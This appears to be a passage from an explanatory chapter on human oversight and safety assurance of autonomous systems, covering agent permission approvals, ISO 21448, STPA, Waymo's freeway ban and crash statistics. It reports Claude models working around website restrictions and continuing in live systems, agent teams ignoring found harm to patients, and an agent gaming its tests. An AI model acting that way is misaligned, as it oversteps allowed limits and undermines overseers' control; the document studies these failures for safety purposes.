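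Most of these statements are compatible. A person can make the final decision and still rely too much on a machine, and the mistaken label may have been older than the software. Amodei's answer establishes who had the authority, but not whether that person could have known about the school. An approver cannot find an error in the underlying record by reading the file more carefully. Someone has to look at the building again, which takes time and staff. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Each target was not reviewed in that time, since many reviewers worked in parallel and in advance, but the rate gives an idea of how much checking such a campaign needs.

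US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could help if the software compares old records with recent images, but would add little if it only reads the same records faster.

### How people approve an agent's actions

Far more people now approve the actions of software agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. This figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

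In an experiment described in the same article, a research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for manual approval, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

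The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for a product with fewer interruptions. Real users may do better, though probably not by enough to make routine approval a strong safeguard.

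People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for many users. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This recreates Bainbridge's problem, because users who have stopped reviewing routine commands now have to review only the difficult ones.

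Many users had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next stop), compared with 5 percent for new users.

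Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17 percent). The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch closely for that long.

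The agent can also stop and ask the user for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. This spares the user from having to watch the agent, but it works only if the model detects that something is unclear.

### Teams of agents

A user who cannot check everything might hope that other agents will. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as one agent working alone. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

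The safety and cost goals were incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between the goals, and the researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. They ran most combinations about 30 times.

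With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

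Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole. When they found that the program harmed patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fits the news task less well, because these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there in only one model.

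Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any file. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently. But a human supervisor of such a team should not assume that some agent has checked the result just because none has complained.

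### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that the policies are based on an untested assumption that people can provide this oversight, when the evidence suggests they cannot. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the employee who uses it.

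Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the decision. This is stricter than Article 14's requirement that makers help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

One objection is that Green's evidence comes largely from people who use algorithmic advice to make judgements, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Stopping a warehouse robot that is heading for a wall is much easier, because the supervisor can see the mistake. Some forms of oversight also improve with better design, so poor results from one form are not a reason to give up on all of them.

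After the Tempe crash, Uber monitored its drivers more closely. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and added training on distraction and emergency manoeuvres. The NTSB said that the second operator and the camera began to address the problem, but gave no figures on how well they worked.

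Human supervisors can fail to step in even when they are watching the road, so gaze cameras cannot fully solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end of the drive the car failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of the 76 hit it while looking straight at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits. They had apparently expected the car to deal with it.

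Practice may help operators more than instruction. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, regular time in a simulator. Training should teach general strategies, because operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they will stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine and telling them straight afterwards that it was a test.

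Companies can also ask supervisors to approve fewer actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify what agents did through its public interface and estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions were irreversible. If supervisors had to approve only those, they would get about one request for every 125 actions, which may be few enough for them to read each one.

None of this helps with failures that take only a second or two. Bainbridge's rule for these is stricter than most oversight policies. Under it, the system must respond reliably by itself, whatever that costs, and nobody should build the system if engineers cannot achieve this and failure would be unacceptable.

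## Defining the task and the conditions of use

A system that acts by itself can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. In December 1999 NASA lost Mars Polar Lander as it descended to the planet. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a false signal. In their account, the legs jolted as they unfolded high above the surface, their sensors registered the jolt as a touchdown, and the software kept that signal and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers knew the sensors could react this way, but the instruction to ignore early signals was left out of the software's written requirements. If the investigators were right, no part broke and the software met its requirements.

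A specification states what a system should do, what it must not do and where people will use it. If the specification has a gap, the system can pass every test based on it and still cause harm.

### Wrong goals, missing constraints and unintended conditions

A made-up hospital robot that carries medicines to the wards shows three ways a specification can fail:

- **Wrong goal.** The hospital scores the robot on trips per day, so it carries one box at a time and makes forty trips where ten would do.
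- **Missing constraint.** The hospital asks for the fastest delivery, and the fastest route runs through an operating theatre. The goal is reasonable, but nobody ruled out this way of reaching it.
- **Use outside the intended conditions.** Engineers designed the robot for dry corridors. A nurse sends it across an icy car park, and it slides into a patient.

Each problem needs a different remedy. The hospital has to change what it rewards, because a faster robot with the wrong goal would only make more pointless trips. It also needs a rule that keeps the robot out of the operating theatre. To deal with the car park, it needs either a robot that can cope with ice or a way to keep this one indoors.

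In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from a missing constraint or a wrong goal. Suppose a software agent deletes the tests it was supposed to pass. If the programmer only forbids deletion, the agent could still write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Asking for code that works on inputs the agent has never seen addresses both problems, which suggests that the original goal was wrong.

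The carmakers' standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers harm that occurs without a fault, a subject known as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software, and is based on the assumption that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. Carmakers can use ISO 21448 to examine that assumption for driving systems from Level 1 to Level 5. It excludes deliberate attacks, which have their own standard.

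ISO also distinguishes an insufficiency of specification, such as an incomplete rule in adaptive cruise control about the gap to the car ahead, from a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor with too short a range. Rewriting the rules cannot extend the sensor's range. Uber's test car in Tempe had both problems. It had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept reclassifying the woman it hit.

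### A robotaxi's operational design domain

A system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, covers the state of the vehicle as well as its surroundings. Under ISO's definition, speed, computing power and the condition of the sensors all count. A short domain for an invented robotaxi service in San Francisco might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | How the car checks |
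|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets in the city | Everywhere else | Its position on the map |
| Road type | Streets with limits up to 45 mph | Freeways, unpaved roads | The map |
| Rain and snow | Rain up to 8 mm an hour | Heavier rain, any snow | Rain sensor, forecasts |
| Visibility | At least 150 metres | Thick fog or smoke | Cameras and lidar |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Ice, flooding | Temperature, wheel slip |
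| Temporary changes | Marked roadworks with an open lane | Full closures, officers directing traffic by hand | Cameras, notices from the city |
| Vehicle | All main sensors clean and working | Any main sensor blocked | Self-tests |

Numerical limits matter because a tester can check a rainfall limit of 8 mm an hour but not a promise to avoid "bad weather". If the car meets conditions outside its operating domain, it has to bring itself to a minimal-risk condition.

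A permit sets where a company may operate its vehicles, which can be a larger area than the domain they are designed to handle. In November 2025 California extended Waymo's permitted area to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In the north, the company had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose. Waymo still had to decide which of the newly permitted places its cars could handle.

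The domain also helps to settle who is at fault when a person switches the system on. ISO counts activating a system outside the domain in the user manual as misuse, even if nothing in the car prevents it. The manufacturer must still plan for misuse it can reasonably foresee. Only deliberate abuse falls outside the standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, gives the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

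### Detecting the edge from inside

The robotaxi can easily check its location and road type, because its map shows the boundary and it can plan routes that stay inside. Visibility is harder to check, because fog impairs the cameras that have to detect it. If a camera shows nothing beyond 100 metres, the road may be empty or the fog may be hiding a stopped lorry.

ISO notes that a complete and correct description of a scene exists only in simulation. On a real road, a car relies on what its sensors perceive, which is incomplete and may be wrong. It can therefore check whether it is within its operating domain only against its own picture of the road. For example, if wind blows over the cones closing a lane and the lane looks open, the car drives into a closure that its domain excludes, even though every check passes. Learned components make this worse because they have trouble detecting inputs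 unlike their training data.

A company can make the checks more sensitive, but false alarms then become a problem. Suppose the car leaves its domain on 100 of every 100,000 trips. A monitor catches 95 of those but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 99,900 trips, which is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are genuine. If each alarm makes a car pull over, the company will be tempted to reduce the sensitivity, and the monitor will then miss more than the five real cases it already misses.

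Choosing the limit is also difficult. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six traffic scenarios. A single limit for all six was too cautious for four of them, so the paper recommends a separate limit for each. That would let the car drive in more conditions, but it would first have to identify the scenario using the same noisy sensors. Averages can also mislead, because two kinds of noise may push the planned path off by the same average amount even if one causes many small errors and the other a few severe ones.

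Some limits on where a system may operate are easier for people to set from outside than for the system to detect. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the agency's rules, which let officials close an area to autonomous vehicles during an incident. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. The car then doesn't have to recognise a gas leak or a police operation itself, but this works only for incidents that someone reports in time.

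Software agents can also be mistaken about their surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The tests' instructions told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later replayed one case with clearer signs that the setting was real, and the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on. Recognizing signs that it is outside its intended conditions of use therefore does not ensure that a system will stop.

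### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are dangerous for the system and whether its developers know about them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car handles it, and tests have confirmed this | Area 2: developers know that the car may behave dangerously |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car would handle it, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the car would behave dangerously, and nobody has noticed |

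The aim, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024), is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. In one of ISO's examples, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The scenario is in Area 3 before anyone has seen it happen, and moves to Area 2 once a test driver reports it. Engineers then look for the triggering condition, the specific circumstance that sets off the error, such as a large sign on a bend that appears to stand in the car's lane. If they correct the error and tests confirm the correction, the scenario moves to Area 1.

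Developers shrink Area 2 through engineering. In the road sign example, they could retrain the classifier, require radar to confirm the obstacle, or disable the function on roads where the error occurs. Disabling the function avoids the error on those roads but doesn't correct the underlying weakness. Developers then have to test again, because a correction can create a new danger. For example, a system that has learned to ignore large flat signs might also ignore the large flat back of a lorry.

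Area 3, the set of unknown unsafe scenarios, shrinks only when people discover those scenarios. ISO 21448 requires developers to accumulate knowledge until the set is as small as possible, according to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024 Review*. They can analyse the design, run simulations and drive long distances on public roads. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that they must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets a criterion set in advance, and must keep monitoring the cars in use. The criterion might be one accident in a stated number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics.

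Simulation speeds up the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents a tool that uses AI to turn descriptions such as "clutter" or "narrow passage" into simulated layouts. When the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the tool flags a possible Area 3 scenario and saves the layout so engineers can rerun it. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a more systematic search that combines 21 driving behaviours, such as merging, with the conditions in the domain.

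The number of combinations of behaviours and conditions grows quickly. For example, 21 behaviours and six conditions with four possible values each give 21 × 4⁶ = 86,016 combinations, not counting differences in the cars' speeds. Developers therefore have to sample, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers several sampling methods. But a generator that combines listed conditions cannot add one that nobody listed, such as "cones blown over by wind", however much computing it uses.

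Nobody can count the scenarios left in Area 3, but there is a way to estimate how often they will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

p ≈ n₁ / N

The chance p that the next dangerous event will be of a new type is about n₁/N, where N is the number of dangerous events recorded so far and n₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If test cars have recorded 400 dangerous events and 12 types have occurred only once, about 3 percent of future dangerous events should be of a type not yet recorded. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so a company that moves from city streets to freeways has to start counting again.

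### A small hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangers that can arise without a broken part. Analysts start with a harm and work out which commands could lead to it, rather than starting with a component and tracing the effects of its failure, as in many older methods. The draft of ISO 21448 has an annex on applying STPA to automated vehicles.

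Suppose a robotaxi is in the right lane of a freeway, and a road crew has closed that lane ahead with a line of cones. The analysis below is invented and does not reconstruct any real incident.

The analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, which here is death or injury to a road worker, a passenger or another driver.

**Hazard.** In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Here, the hazard is that the car is inside the closed lane. The car might pass through without touching anyone, but the analysts assume that a worker is about to step out from behind a truck.

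**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what. The planner sends commands to the car, the sensors return information, the company updates the software and map, and the road authority announces closures. For each command, they check four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "move to the left lane", these might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
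| Missing when the car needs it | The planner stays in the right-hand lane as the cones close it |
| Given when it causes danger | The planner moves left while a lorry is alongside |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner starts to move after the car has passed the first cones |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car stops moving sideways while it is across two lanes |

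Each unsafe command leads to a rule, called a constraint. For the missing command, the constraint is that the car must leave a closing lane, or stop, before the first cone. Engineers can turn this into a distance. At 30 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared to be gentle enough for the traffic behind, the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres to stop. If the software takes a second to recognise the closure, the car covers another 30 metres. The perception software must therefore recognise a closed lane from at least 180 metres away, which a tester can check on a track.

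Finally, the analysts ask why the planner might break the rule. The software may treat the cones as separate small objects with room to drive between them, the map may show the lane as open, or the road authority may have announced the closure late. Some of these causes are outside the car, so some of the new rules apply to the company or the road authority. For example, the company might have to send a reported closure to every car within a minute.

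The analysis also shows why "stop if in doubt" is a poor general rule. A car stopped in a freeway lane where traffic is moving is also a hazard, so the analysts have to weigh that danger against the danger of the closed lane before they choose a rule.

STPA can begin before anyone has built the system, when the design is still easy to change. STPA does not estimate how likely any of these events are, and the result depends on what the analysts know about roads. For example, a team that had never heard of police holding back freeway traffic would probably not write a rule about it.

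### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 after its cars drove into sections closed for construction. It then recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis over at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 News. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

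On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into work zones, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

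The goal was sound, since the service is meant to take passengers to their destination by freeway. A missing constraint could explain the first entries, but it is a weak explanation for November, because the recall had made the danger explicit by then. Waymo told Engadget in the summer that it had found room for improvement in "performance around freeway construction zones". This points to a performance insufficiency, in which the company knows what the car should do but the car does not do it reliably. If Waymo's domain excluded closed lanes, its cars also left their domain without detecting that they had done so.

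Under ISO 21448, the November closure was an Area 2 scenario, meaning one known to be hazardous. Waymo knew about it and had tried to correct it, but Potter reports that the DMV thought the earlier corrections had not worked. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests that they share a weakness, although Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated".

The traffic break looks more like a missing constraint. A car can stay in its lane, keep its distance and obey the speed limit, and still wrongly overtake a police car that is holding traffic back. The car may also have failed to recognise the patrol cars, in which case a better rule would not have helped.

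Waymo responded by narrowing the conditions of use. It suspended driverless freeway rides in every city that had them, including those outside California, and kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The suspension removes the danger on freeways immediately, whatever its cause, but does not make the cars better at recognising closures. They still drive on city streets, which also have roadworks, though speeds there are usually lower. Waymo cites its low rate of injury crashes, but the DMV acted on one specific danger. Potter reports that the department wants proof, before lifting the ban, that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

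### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had submitted information where it should not have and, in many cases, had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

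The agent seems mainly to have lacked a constraint. Its tasks were generally legitimate, but it did not treat a refusal as a reason to stop. A person usually takes a locked door to mean that the owner wants people to stay out. An agent trained to complete tasks may treat it as another problem to solve, unless its instructions or training establish otherwise. If the training rewarded finished tasks and gave no credit for stopping, the goal was also partly wrong, and forbidding more methods would still leave others open.

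During these evaluations, the agent could reach real organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. A form it submitted by mistake could go to one of them, whereas in a closed copy of a website it would reach nobody.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company is improving its monitoring and plans to report on its models' behaviour more often. Like Waymo, Anthropic first narrowed the conditions of use, which protects outsiders without relying on the model's judgement.

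Customers use Claude on the live web, so an evaluation restricted to copied pages may miss problems that appear only on real sites, such as an unusual login page or a form with unclear instructions. Anthropic could make the copies more realistic, but it would probably leave out features nobody had thought to include.

Agents also need something like an operational design domain. For an agent that researches public records, the domain could list the sites the agent may read, the accounts it may use and the kinds of form it may submit. It could also require the agent to stop and report whenever a site refuses access. Software outside the agent can enforce the list of sites. The rule about refusals is harder to enforce, because a site may state its limits only in a sentence on a page, which the agent has to recognise as a limit.

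## Showing that a system is safe enough

After a company has defined a system's task and conditions of use, it has to show with good evidence that the system is safe enough for that task in those conditions. Engineers call this assurance. Self-driving cars are the best case to study because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles and regulators can compare them with human drivers.

### Safer than which driver?

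Before Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act, the country's law reform bodies consulted the public on three possible safety standards for self-driving cars, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). A car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. International rules add another standard, the absence of unreasonable risk.

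Whether a system counts as safe enough can depend on the standard used. Suppose human drivers in a city average 4 injury crashes per million miles, and those who are sober, rested and attentive average 2. A robotaxi there has 3, one of which happens because it fails to give way to cyclists at a certain type of junction. The robotaxi is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. It also arguably poses an unreasonable risk, because the company could correct this known fault at little cost with a software update. The update would lower the rate to 2, the same as a careful driver's, but a regulator would still have to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

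In June 2026 the UK government proposed that self-driving cars should meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It pointed out that this is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It decided against a higher standard, partly because companies said nobody had defined one or could measure it. The draft lists behaviour to test, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, much as a driving examiner would, but does not set a crash rate that a car must achieve.

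A crash rate for careful drivers would be hard to calculate. Police record crashes involving drunk drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and paying attention. Road data can therefore show whether a self-driving car crashes less often than the average driver, but comparing it with a careful driver requires other evidence, such as simulation or a driving test.

The absence of unreasonable risk is the broadest and vaguest standard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that earlier UN and EU rules for automated driving both use it, with human driving as the baseline. But the review found it unclear how regulators should handle anything beyond accident totals. For example, an automated car might halve injuries to people in vehicles but double injuries to cyclists. If cyclists were a small share of the injured, total injuries would still fall.

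One way to prevent some of these trade-offs is to compare each level of injury separately. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this with the condition

k · λ(system) < λ(human)

where λ is the number of incidents per hour of driving and k is a safety factor. The system has to meet the condition at every level, so fewer bruises cannot make up for more deaths. The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Including those collisions can change the result a good deal, because a careful car that other drivers keep hitting would look dangerous.

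### How many miles prove a death rate?

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, and each death is a separate event, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r, a tester needs this chance to be 5 percent or less. That happens when rn reaches about 3, the natural logarithm of 20, so

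n = 3 / r

A fleet with a death rate of exactly r would average three deaths over that distance, and would have none only one time in twenty.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and there could be no deaths in that time.

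If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the rate within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

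The calculation is still correct, but companies now have far more cars. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, whereas Waymo, which grew out of that project, drives millions of miles a week. However, a company can collect this much evidence only by putting the cars on public roads, so it has to decide whether they are safe enough before it has that evidence.

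### Waymo's record

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
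| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It counts every crash regardless of fault. This may explain why rear-end crashes fell least, because a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

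Some of the choices in this benchmark favour Waymo. It assumes that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human injury figures to match. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82, so the main result does not depend on it. The human figures also include old cars without modern safety features. But in a study of insurance claims, Waymo's reduction in bodily injury claims fell only from 92 to 90 percent when the comparison was limited to recent models. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

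The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

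IIHS still had to use mileage supplied by Waymo, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal government, but this method cannot show how often the cars crash. Waymo's results are therefore not evidence that driverless cars in general are safe.

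There is much less evidence on deaths. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of driving, and even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Waymo's record includes a death if crashes are counted regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough to report a separate result for deaths.

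Still, about 3 crashes with serious injury or death instead of about 58 is strong indirect evidence. For Waymo to have a higher death rate than human drivers, its serious crashes would have to be fatal far more often than theirs. Nothing in the data suggests this, but ruling it out will take more miles of driving.

### A new version of the software

Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles using many versions of its software. The average over those miles is weak evidence of how safe a version installed last week is, because retraining a network to recognise roadworks changes parameters that the network also uses to recognise people.

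Suppose an update doubled Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 3 million miles, the expected number of injury crashes would rise from two to four. The old version would have four or more by chance about one time in seven, so the company could not be sure that anything was wrong. The new rate would also still be far below the human benchmark of 3.77, so a comparison with human drivers would not reveal the decline. A doubled death rate could go unnoticed for hundreds of millions of miles.

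Changing where the cars drive causes the same problem. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82 percent figure was not evidence that the cars could handle the closures that led to California's freeway ban.

A company therefore needs a way to judge each version before release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's review as an assessment of the risk remaining with each new deployment. Much of the evidence for such a review has to come from simulation.

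### Simulation and scenario tests

In a simulator, the driving software receives computer-generated sensor data and its commands move a virtual car. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small changes, such as a wetter road or a pedestrian who walks faster, without putting anyone at risk.

To turn such tests into an estimate of risk, engineers divide driving into scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the method. For each scenario in the system's operational design domain, the engineers multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the result, and then they add up the scenarios. With invented numbers and only three scenarios, the sum might look like this:

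| Scenario | Times per million miles | Crash probability in simulation | Share of crashes that injure someone | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 200 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 20 | 1% | 60% | 0.12 |
| Roadworks close the lane | 5 | 2% | 30% | 0.03 |
| Total | | | | 0.17 |

The pedestrian scenario accounts for most of the risk, so the engineers know to work on it first. They can also test the next version in exactly the same situations, which is impossible in real traffic.

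The accuracy of the total depends on the accuracy of the simulator. Suppose the virtual lidar detects people in dark clothing more easily than the real one does, and the true crash probability in the pedestrian scenario is 3 percent instead of 1 percent. The true total is then 0.41, more than twice the estimate. Running ten times as many simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

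Simulated people cause errors too. The simplest method replays recorded traffic, but recorded drivers cannot react to the new software. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Engineers can replace the recordings with models of human drivers, but these can also behave unrealistically. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested one such model on 3,279 lane changes that people had made on a highway. Even after training on each lane change, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7 percent of cases. Its designers meant it to help a car's controller predict other drivers, but traffic simulated with it would be just as unrealistic.

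A model of a human driver can also serve as the standard of comparison. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that the model has to represent a careful and competent driver, since a car could outperform a poor driver and still be unsafe. Waymo (2022) modeled a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger, then tested the model and its own software in reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 situations that could have ended in a collision, the software avoided 12 collisions and the model driver avoided 10. The software did well against a demanding standard, but a difference of two collisions could easily be due to chance.

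Engineers can check a simulator by staging some of its scenarios on a test track with dummies and comparing the results. If the real car stops in 34 metres and the virtual one in 30, the simulator is off by 4 metres, at least for that scenario. A 60 mph pile-up is harder to stage, and engineers need the simulator most for the rarest crashes. Under the UN's 2026 rules, manufacturers must show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

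### Why checking the code is not enough

Aviation engineers faced the shortage of test data long before carmakers did. To show by flying alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. So they also examine how the software works internally.

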